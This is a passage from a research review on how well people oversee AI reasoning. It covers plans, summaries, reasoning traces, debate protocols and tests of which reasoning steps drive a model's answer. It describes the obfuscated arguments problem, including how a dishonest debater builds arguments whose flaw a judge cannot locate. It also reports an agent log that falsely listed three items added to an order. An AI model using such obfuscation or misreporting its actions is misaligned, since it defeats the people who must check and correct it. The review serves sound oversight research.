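When an AI agent books a flight or pays a bill, a person may see only its plan before it acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 online participants use a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. Participants read each plan and said whether they trusted that following it could lead to a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that a plan covered every requirement and all the necessary details.

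The table shows the results for the 63 participants who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
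| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

He and colleagues call trust calibrated when someone trusts a plan rated 5 or distrusts any other plan. By this measure, people could not tell good plans from flawed ones. Another 64 participants saw the same plans and also could not edit them, but they checked the agent's actions later. Across both groups, people trusted flawed plans as often as good ones, 87% of the time.

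This makes people look worse than they were, because the ratings often failed to predict the outcome. The credit card plan got a 3, yet the agent completed the task correctly in 78% of runs, so trusting the plan was reasonable. The trip plan got a 5, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who trusted that plan count as well calibrated, although nearly every run failed.

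The flaw in the currency plan was hard to see from the plan itself. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. A tutorial had explained this rule, but someone comparing the plan with the request would still have found nothing missing. To judge the plan, they had to know how the agent would carry it out.

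Across the whole experiment, 717 runs had a plan rated 5, including some plans that participants had edited. Of those runs, 235 (33%) still gave a wrong result. In about half of the failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong value, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. Current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes, but reading the plan still wouldn't reveal the ones that remain.

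### Does editing help?

A person who can edit a plan might study it more closely than one who can only approve or reject it. In an influential study, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with two tools, built on GPT-4 Turbo, that let users inspect and change a data analysis as it developed.

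Phasewise covered the whole task in three phases. It showed the AI's assumptions about the output and each relevant column of the data, then a plan with some optional steps, and then the code. Users could edit each phase before moving on to the next. Stepwise handled one subgoal at a time. For each subgoal, it listed a few assumptions with matching actions, let the user edit them, and then showed the code and its result before proposing the next subgoal. The baseline was a chatbot that listed its assumptions and then wrote all the code at once. Users could not edit the assumptions or the code; they could only send another message.

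Eighteen experienced Python users did two tasks with each tool. The researchers chose tasks that the AI failed every time without help, such as listing the five best-rated Nivea products from a table with messy ratings and several Nivea sub-brands. Participants knew their job was to find and correct the AI's mistakes.

Participants felt more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise than with the chatbot, and found the results easier to check. However, Phasewise overwhelmed them significantly more than the chatbot did, because it showed so much at once. Stepwise showed less at a time, but several participants complained that they couldn't see what was coming next. In both tools, changing an early assumption erased any later edits, so some participants avoided making such changes.

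Greater control didn't clearly lead to better checking. In 31 of 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when errors remained, and the researchers had to point the errors out. This happened 13 times with the chatbot, 10 times with Phasewise and 8 times with Stepwise. The differences were not significant (p = 0.606), though a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest benefit. Every task contained errors, so we also can't tell from this study whether the tools led people to change things that were already right.

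Participants' comments explain some of the difficulty. Several wanted to see a result before editing anything, partly because the plan didn't explain how the AI would calculate or handle something. One expected errors in the code even if the plan looked reasonable. Phasewise was more useful when it displayed the data beside the assumptions. In a task about television dramas, one participant saw "Unknown" in the list of genres and immediately changed the assumption about that column. The plan alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

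The agent experiment shows that editing can also do harm. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to about 11%, so most participants still didn't separate the two transactions. But edits lowered the average rating of each of the three plans that had started at 5. Correct outcomes for the alarm task fell from about 92% to 78%.

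Some participants could also approve or change each action as the agent worked. This helped with the Japan trip, where the agent chose the wrong itinerary during execution. With the original plan, correct outcomes rose from 6% to 23%, so most runs still failed even though a participant could have rejected the wrong itinerary. Taking part in planning and execution increased participants' mental workload and lowered their confidence.

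A narrower intervention is to ask people a question about the plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes users stop and think before they can continue. In each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a bad step in an analysis of product reviews, the omission of a necessary step in tidying meeting minutes, and irrelevant steps in a news summary.

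Participants judged twice whether the plan and draft were ready to use. Between the two judgments, one group picked a step and identified an assumption the AI might have made in choosing it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Combining the two questions brought no extra benefit and may have been worse. Participants still considered the what-if question more helpful. As with the maps in *GRAPHIONALE*, people preferred the less effective design.

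This result fits the argument for writing out unstated premises, because a plan lists actions, but the mistake may be in the belief that makes an action seem sensible.

The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because only one task besides the simple warm-up had a sound plan. Ghosh and colleagues also made every draft follow its plan, so each draft contained its plan's errors and no others. They did this to keep the experiment manageable, but it excluded failures like the one that ruined the Japan trip.

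### Summaries of finished work

A summary is written after the reasoning, so it can include mistakes made along the way, but readers may not use it to look for them. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 American adults ten LSAT-style logic problems and an AI chatbot to help. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw a full reasoning trace before each answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer. The AI got five of the ten problems right.

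| Average | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The group that saw full traces did worse at the task, but this may be partly because a different model wrote them. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, while GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries for the other two groups. The researchers used a second model because GPT-5's full trace is hidden. They made the comparison fairer by choosing problems on which both models scored five out of ten, but one model may still have written clearer explanations or made more convincing mistakes.

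Readers of full traces also had to press a button to see the AI's answer, while the other groups saw it automatically. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both differences and argue that the button should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so the harm from full traces may be greater than it appears. That may be right, but it doesn't address the difference between the models. A better test would compare a full trace with a summary of the same trace.

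The comparison between summaries and answers alone doesn't have this problem, since GPT-5 produced both. Out of ten problems, people with summaries solved 0.07 fewer than people with answers alone (95% confidence interval from about 0.37 fewer to 0.23 more), so any benefit was probably less than a quarter of a problem. Summaries still significantly increased people's trust in the AI, which was wrong half the time.

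Summaries didn't help people judge their own performance either. For each group, the researchers calculated how often a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and the averages were 59% for answers alone, 56% for full traces and 59% for summaries.

People used the summaries in different ways. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 29% of summary readers described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's, while 28% described mostly taking the AI's answer. Among readers of full traces, 21% described the first approach and 35% the second. Some full-trace readers found the text so long that they asked the chatbot to shorten it.

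These participants were solving problems, while an overseer has to judge whether the AI's reasoning is sound. The scores also combine problems the AI got right with problems it got wrong. A summary could have made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, leaving the total almost unchanged.

When a summary describes an agent's actions, people also have to judge whether those actions happened as described. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a research tool in which an agent operates a web browser. The tool displays a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company worked with the agent on several tasks at once. The final results were wrong in 16 of 31 completed attempts at the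 three set tasks. In one attempt, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order, but the agent had added only two. The participant read the log and believed it.

In the second study, 12 people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's specification, fewer with one based on citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

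The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, also with 12 people, participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with this interface than with the original display. Accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change in a study this small. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the agent's answer was 0.85 standard deviations higher with the new interface.

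The flowchart result and the assumptions result from the writing experiment both support asking what the task requires rather than whether the process looks sensible. But requirements are hard to check when the agent has overlooked something. One task in the first study was to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, the agent didn't scroll down to the examples in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. A summary could accurately describe everything the agent did without indicating that there were recipes it never reached.

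## Which errors do people miss, and why do they accept them?

People miss errors that leave out something necessary, like the one in the recipe search, more often than errors that appear in the text. The best evidence comes from Park and colleagues' moral reasoning experiment, in which 800 people each saw one image, a short description of the situation, a chain of reasoning and a verdict.

The researchers used GPT-4V to write error-free chains, which two people checked. They left some chains clean and planted one error in each of the others:

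- Omission: they deleted a sentence the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- Contradiction: they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- Hallucination: they added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

Half of the verdicts matched the label in the dataset. The table shows how many people said the reasoning contained an error.

| Chain | All verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
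|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and a hallucination by comparing a sentence with the image, but an omission leaves nothing to compare. Park and colleagues add that some participants may have noticed the gap but thought the missing step too obvious to state. Some of the misses would then be harmless, although a reader who fills a gap automatically may never ask whether the missing premise is true.

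People flagged every kind of chain, including the clean ones, more often when the verdict was wrong. This is partly reasonable, since a wrong verdict suggests an earlier error, and some people who flagged a "clean" chain may have been objecting to its final inference. But it means many participants were reacting to the verdict. The group figures give a d′ for omissions of about 1.3 when the verdict was right and 0.6 when it was wrong, so disagreeing with the verdict made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting flawed reasoning. The 1.3 figure is imprecise because the 4% false-alarm rate represents only about four people.

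### How often is a flag right?

Suppose people check 1,000 chains, of which 100 have an omission and the rest are clean. The 10% rate is an assumption. With the overall rates from the experiment, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chains with an omission | 39 | 61 |
| 900 clean chains | 140 | 760 |

Only 39 of the 179 flags, or 22%, would be right. Passing the check would also be weak evidence that a chain has no omission, because 7.4% of the unflagged chains would still have one, compared with 10% of all chains.

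These results depend heavily on the assumed rate of omissions. If 60% of chains had an omission, 79% of the flags would be right. Park and colleagues also examined unedited chains from six models, but their figures don't establish the real rate. They say omissions account for roughly 56% to 68% of the chains, yet they report errors of any kind in only 23% of the chains from one of those models, GPT-5.2. The higher figures may instead be omissions' share of all errors.

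How well people flag omissions also depends on the share of verdicts that are right. If 90% of verdicts were right, and omissions were equally common under right and wrong verdicts, people would catch 33 of the 100 omissions and wrongly flag 57 clean chains. About 37% of their flags would then be right, but they would still miss two thirds of the omissions.

Language models had the same difficulty as people when asked the same question. In a test with five attempts per chain, one model caught every contradiction on all five attempts, but it caught only 42% of the omissions even once.

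The wording of the question made a large difference. With the general question, a model caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean chains. Adding definitions of the three error types raised the share of omissions caught to 79% with no more false alarms. Also telling the model to check for a missing premise raised it to 90%, but the model then wrongly flagged half the clean chains. At the assumed 10% error rate, 31% of its flags would be correct with the definitions alone and 17% with the extra instruction.

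Park and colleagues point out that this kind of prompt helps only if the person writing it already suspects the right type of error. They didn't test the definitions on people. In the experiment on writing plans, a question about assumptions reduced over-reliance, which suggests that people might benefit as well.

### Why visible steps don't reveal a missing one

An invented example shows why dividing the text doesn't solve the problem. A model looks at a photograph of a man wheeling a bicycle out of a garden and writes:

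1. The man is taking the bicycle away.
2. The bicycle belongs to someone else.
3. The owner has not given permission.
4. So the man is stealing it.

If the model leaves out step 3, a display with numbered steps shows two true statements and a conclusion that sounds natural. The conclusion could still be false, because the man may have borrowed the bicycle.

Numbering the steps encourages readers to check whether each one is true. To find a missing premise, they have to ask what else must be true for the conclusion to follow, and they can't find the answer on the page. Splitting the text into smaller steps doesn't help, because the premise isn't in the text. An argument map can help, but only because the person drawing it has to write out the missing premise.

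### When nobody can find the faulty step

Sometimes a step in the text is faulty but nobody can tell which one. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it while testing debate, a proposed method of oversight in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a human judge picks a winner. In their version, a debater supports an answer with smaller claims, the debate moves to one of them, and this repeats until the claim is simple enough to judge. An honest debater who knows which claim is false can steer the debate towards it.

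Barnes and Christiano had people play the debaters, mainly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that the honest debater knew was wrong but couldn't fault at any particular step. The honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being false.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Mathematical tests show that it isn't prime but don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any factors picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these two claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one is false could use that ability to find the factors. The debater can keep dividing the ranges until almost every range really does contain no factor, so a judge who checks one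 will almost always find that the claim about it is true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, who could see that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind a test. The physics arguments contained no such clue. To build an argument like these, a debater picks a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest person would say. The claim should be likely to be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater accumulates false claims that make the answer easy to defend.

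The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. In the honest physics arguments they drew, about 30 claims covered less than half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. Even that may not be enough for the whole argument, because small doubts about each step add up, as they do in the scores for long solutions.

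Spot checks are weak too. If one of 100 steps is false and a reader checks ten at random, the reader has a 10% chance of finding the error, even if they would recognise it on sight.

These debates show that people can build such arguments, but not how often a language model would do so. They covered only a few questions, and nobody systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls this problem the primary failure mode for the claim that a debate reaches the same result as checking the full argument.

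### Replies from debate theory

One reply, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge. This lets an honest debater win without excessive computation, but it removes much of debate's appeal, which was settling a huge argument by examining a small part of it.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) instead removed the need to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the argument is obfuscated, the estimator can give many claims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably identify an unreasonable probability among them. The estimator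 can therefore defeat the argument by expressing only general doubt.

Some correct arguments also lose, because the prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't tell a correct unstable argument from a false one. They fixed an error in an earlier version of their main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

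*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler procedure. The opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to errors in single claims. Otherwise, the opponent picks a claim to examine further at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure.

Their example is a statement that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose a debater says that two thirds of the papers support it, when in fact no majority does. The debater must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so the chance of catching a false claim by checking one of the supposedly supporting papers is at least

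(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

If the debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the statement, one misreported paper could change the result, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. One error also breaks an argument in which every step must hold, and if the argument has n steps, checking one at random has a 1 in n chance of finding the error.

These chances multiply when each claim rests on further claims. With a 1 in 4 chance at each of three levels, a single run catches a false answer at least 1 time in 64, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. Those 190 runs are far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of an argument with 99 claims at every branch. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only to answer separate questions.

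An overseer can therefore rely more on spot checks when a conclusion has many separate pieces of support, and much less for a calculation or proof in which every step must be right. But the theory assumes that people judge the final, simple claims correctly, and Park and colleagues found that people make mistakes even on short chains.

### Agreement and confident wording

In Park and colleagues' experiment, people who missed the error in a flawed chain trusted the system almost as much as people trusted it after clean chains, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. Those who flagged an error rated their trust at 1.99. Trust and agreement with the verdict were strongly correlated (r = 0.82), and people who agreed more or trusted more were less likely to report an error (r = −0.29 and −0.45). The correlations don't show whether agreement made people less careful or whether noticing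 an error made them disagree.

The researchers also varied how confident the wording was. People reported an error in 50.4% of chains with hedged wording such as "might", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording such as "definitely". Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages average 46%, compared with 58% for the three kinds of flawed chain, so they seem to include clean chains. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, although the paper reports that the effect was strongest for omissions.

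Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, found that confidence did affect trust. They asked 68 people to accept or reject six AI answers to factual questions. Each answer came with correct or flawed reasoning, which ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt, or with no such sentence. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with certainty, 91% when it ended with neither and 84% when it ended with doubt. Each person saw all three kinds of ending, which may have made the differences more noticeable than in Park and colleagues' experiment, where each person saw only one.

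Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. They weren't necessarily wrong to accept the latter, because flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer. In the paper's example, the model says that Miami is in California but correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast, so a participant who spotted the mistake could still reasonably accept the answer.

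Sun and colleagues also tested showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay or only when the participant pressed a button, and found no significant effect of timing. With 22 or 23 people per version, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Several participants said they wanted separate steps to see where an answer went wrong, but the study didn't compare ways of dividing the reasoning.

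### Arguments for and against

People might accept fewer wrong answers if they saw the case against an answer as well as the case for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates, who knew the subjects but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

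| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

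Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference. The table only partly supports this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but traces raised acceptance only of right ones. People who saw traces made as many correct judgements as those who saw arguments for and against. Every kind of explanation also reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is the paper's measure of false trust.

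People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. However, each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so the 7-point improvement over the answer alone is about one standard error, and the paper's main text reports no significance tests. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is not strong evidence that showing both sides works better than showing a trace.

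The clearest sign of persuasion in the data is that participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they said the trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but only 35.6% when they said it didn't. They also judged correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7%). Some people may have called a trace helpful because they already agreed with the answer. Even so, an overseer shouldn't take a feeling of understanding as a sign that the answer is right.

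*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also supports showing both sides. Across several experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. After a debate between two copies of the model, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser that defended one statement, which could be the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

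The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final lead over the adviser group was only about 9 points. The improvement is still encouraging, because participants had to weigh the arguments without an answer key. But the arguments were written to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge a model's own reasoning alongside a set of objections to it.

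### Contradictions and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources on a larger scale. In the study, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

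| What Theta gave | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with right answers and, slightly, with wrong ones. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Participants agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers by almost 9 points.

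Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in answers to particular questions, so differences between the questions could explain some of the gap.

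Most people therefore accepted a wrong answer even when the explanation contained evidence against it. Park and colleagues' participants flagged 69.0% of contradictions, but they were asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Kim and colleagues' participants only had to answer the question, which is closer to how people normally use an AI system. An overseer who isn't asked to look for errors may catch fewer of them than participants who were.

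The sources were useful, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some people said a missing source made them suspicious, and others said seeing one made an answer more credible, so a link can affect trust even if nobody checks it. When Theta was wrong and had provided sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Even those who opened a source usually answered incorrectly, though the sources were mostly accurate and relevant.

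## Do the steps that look important affect the model's answer?

Researchers change a reasoning trace in several ways to test whether a step affected what the model wrote later. Their results differ partly because the tests measure different things.

Levy and colleagues deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model rewrite a later sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had the model replace a sentence with something else and continue to a final answer. Du and colleagues compared how often the model reached its answer when it continued from just before a step and from just after it. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced AttriCoT, a method that deletes parts of a trace and measures how likely the model still is to write each later part.

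| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Delete a sentence and regenerate a later one (Levy and colleagues) | Would the later sentence have said something else? |
| Replace a sentence and compare final answers (Bogdan and colleagues) | Would the model have given different answers if it had said something else here? |
| Compare outcomes before and after a step (Du and colleagues) | Did this step make the final answer more likely than it already was? |
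| Fit a model of how earlier parts affect later ones (Wei and colleagues) | Does this part make the exact wording of a later part more likely? |

### Can people predict the effect of a deletion?

The deletion test is the only one of these tests that researchers also gave to people. Participants answered 29% of the questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. All 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each answered the same 50 questions, which came from 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 grade-school problems. As a hint, participants saw how the target sentence would begin after the correct deletion.

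Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor more time on a question made a significant difference.

Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, a large gap that the overall average doesn't show. The Qwen score is about five standard errors below what guessing would produce, so participants weren't choosing at random. They shared ideas about which sentences mattered, but on the Qwen questions those ideas usually didn't match the results of the deletion test.

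Majority votes did little better. At least half the participants chose the same sentence on 25 questions, and that choice was correct on 10 of them (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but the results section gives 40%, and 42% of 25 isn't a whole number. Random choices would have been correct on 10 or more of the 25 questions about 7% of the time.

Sample questions in the paper suggest why sensible readers did badly. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose an earlier sentence that said Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, a fact the calculation needs. But the trace repeats that fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention had no effect. The correct choice was "Seattle has 20 sheep", although another sentence also gave that number.

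In another trace, the model had already worked out that 16 glasses cost $64 when it wrote the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" Deleting the opening line, "Okay, let's see," made the model state the total cost instead. This removed a self-check but probably left the answer at $64.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people see in a trace differs from the process the model follows. Their results support this for one kind of influence, the effect of a single deletion on the wording of a later sentence. There are several reasons not to extend it to the model's answer:

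- Both models solved all the problems, so few of the sentences are likely to have decided an answer.
- The researchers removed one sentence at a time, so a fact that appeared twice could seem to have no effect. The original question also stayed in the prompt.
- The sentence just before the target was never an option, because the model would simply have written it again. Readers might often have chosen it.
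- The models always wrote the most likely next token. A deletion could therefore change the target by tipping a near tie, while a fall in a token's probability from 99% to 60% would change nothing.

Barez and colleagues warn that deleting steps may leave a trace the model would never have produced, so a change in its behaviour could be a reaction to strange text. A better test of what people understand would use the model's own continuations and ask about final answers to problems it sometimes gets wrong.

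### Replacing a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues used problems of that kind, though without human readers. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. The researchers tested each sentence using rollouts, which are fresh completions sampled from a chosen point in the reasoning:

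1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and sample 100 rollouts. The model writes a new sentence each time and continues to an answer.
2. Keep the rollouts in which the new sentence differs enough in meaning from the original.
3. Cut the trace just after the original sentence and sample 100 more rollouts.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

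The model rewrites everything after the cut, so later sentences can't preserve the information that the test was meant to remove.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was on course to answer 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the correct answer is 19. In the 13th sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal, and the share of rollouts that reached the answer 19 rose sharply. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not show that this sentence mattered, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

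The same difference appeared across the 20 traces. Sentences containing plans or doubts had more effect than calculations or recalled facts in the replacement test, while calculations had the most effect in the interruption test. These results are compatible because a plan can determine which calculation the model does, and the calculation then supplies the number. But a display that faded every sentence with a low replacement score would fade much of the arithmetic, where a reader might find the mistake.

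The choice of test also affects which links between sentences look strong. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to a sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The results had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those from replacement. They consider this substantial, since the replacement results are noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Still, the two methods could produce quite different maps of influence.

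### Advantage

Du and colleagues borrow a measure called advantage from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by rewarding good outcomes. Let s be the prompt and all the reasoning so far, and let a be the next step.

- V(s) is the chance of a chosen outcome if the model continues from s.
- Q(s,a) is the chance of that outcome if the model continues after adding step a.
- The advantage of the step is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

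The outcome can be either a correct answer or whatever answer the trace reached. The researchers mostly use the second, which suits the question of what drove the model because it also works when the answer is wrong.

The two self-checks mentioned at the start of the report show how this works. They come from a trace for a competition geometry problem that the model answered correctly. At step 220, the model suspects an error in how it set up the problem, and the advantage is zero. At step 305, it suspects the coordinates of point A, which turn out to contain a sign error, and the advantage is large:

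A = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

According to the paper, the two steps look equally important from the text alone. That slightly overstates the similarity, because step 305 names a particular point, and a reader might expect more from a specific suspicion than from a vague one. However, advantage depends on how likely the model was to reach the answer anyway, which a reader can't see.

Advantage shows whether a step made the trace's final answer more or less likely, while KL divergence only measures how much the distribution of answers changed. Suppose a trace ends in 36. Before some step, 50% of rollouts end in 36, 40% in 42 and 10% in 48. After it, 50% end in 36, 10% in 42 and 40% in 48. The KL divergence is about 0.42, but the advantage is zero because the step did not change the probability of 36.

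The two tests also make different comparisons. Advantage compares a step with whatever the model would have written on average, including that same step. The replacement test compares it only with alternatives. Du and colleagues prove that, if p is the chance that the model would have written the step anyway,

advantage over the alternatives = A ÷ (1 − p)

For example, suppose a model reads a question correctly 90% of the time. It always succeeds when it reads the question correctly, and succeeds half the time when it misreads it. Its chance of success before reading the question, V, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the correct reading has an advantage of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.1 chance of a misreading gives the correct reading's advantage over a misreading, which is 0.5. The step looks minor on the first measure because the model usually gets it right.

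### Telling a real change from noise

Researchers have to estimate V and Q from rollouts. Du and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts from each point in a trace. If the true chance is 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 10. A step that does nothing will therefore appear to change the chance by at least 10 points about a third of the time. In a trace with hundreds of steps, many would look important by accident.

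The 42-point rise at step 305 is far too large to be this kind of noise. But the researchers would have needed about 392 rollouts from each step to reliably detect a 10-point change between neighbouring steps.

Instead, they used changepoint detection, which treats the estimates as flat stretches separated by jumps. If the chance stays level for 25 steps before a jump and 25 steps after it, each side has 1,250 rollouts, and the standard error of the difference between the two sides falls to 2 points. The software adds a jump only if the jump improves the fit enough to outweigh a penalty. The researchers call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that its jump exceeds 10 points and the jump can be located at that step alone.

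To check the method, they split the rollouts in half. Of the steps they identified as consequential using one half, 97% to 99% were also consequential in the other, compared with only 10% to 36% of the steps found by comparing neighbours.

In exchange for this reliability, the method can mistake a gradual rise for a sudden one. When the researchers simulated a chance that rose steadily over five steps, the method attributed the whole rise to one step 81% of the time. They estimate that between 4% and 13% of traces contain a climb that could cause this mistake, with the highest figure for a model in thinking mode. The method can also miss small contributions, so fifty steps that each add one percentage point could decide an answer without any of them counting as consequential.

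Under this definition, only about 2% of steps are consequential for a 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. Responses to hard competition problems nearly always contain at least one consequential step, while responses to easy problems often contain none. This difference supports the concern about testing readers on grade-school arithmetic.

### Steps with no advantage

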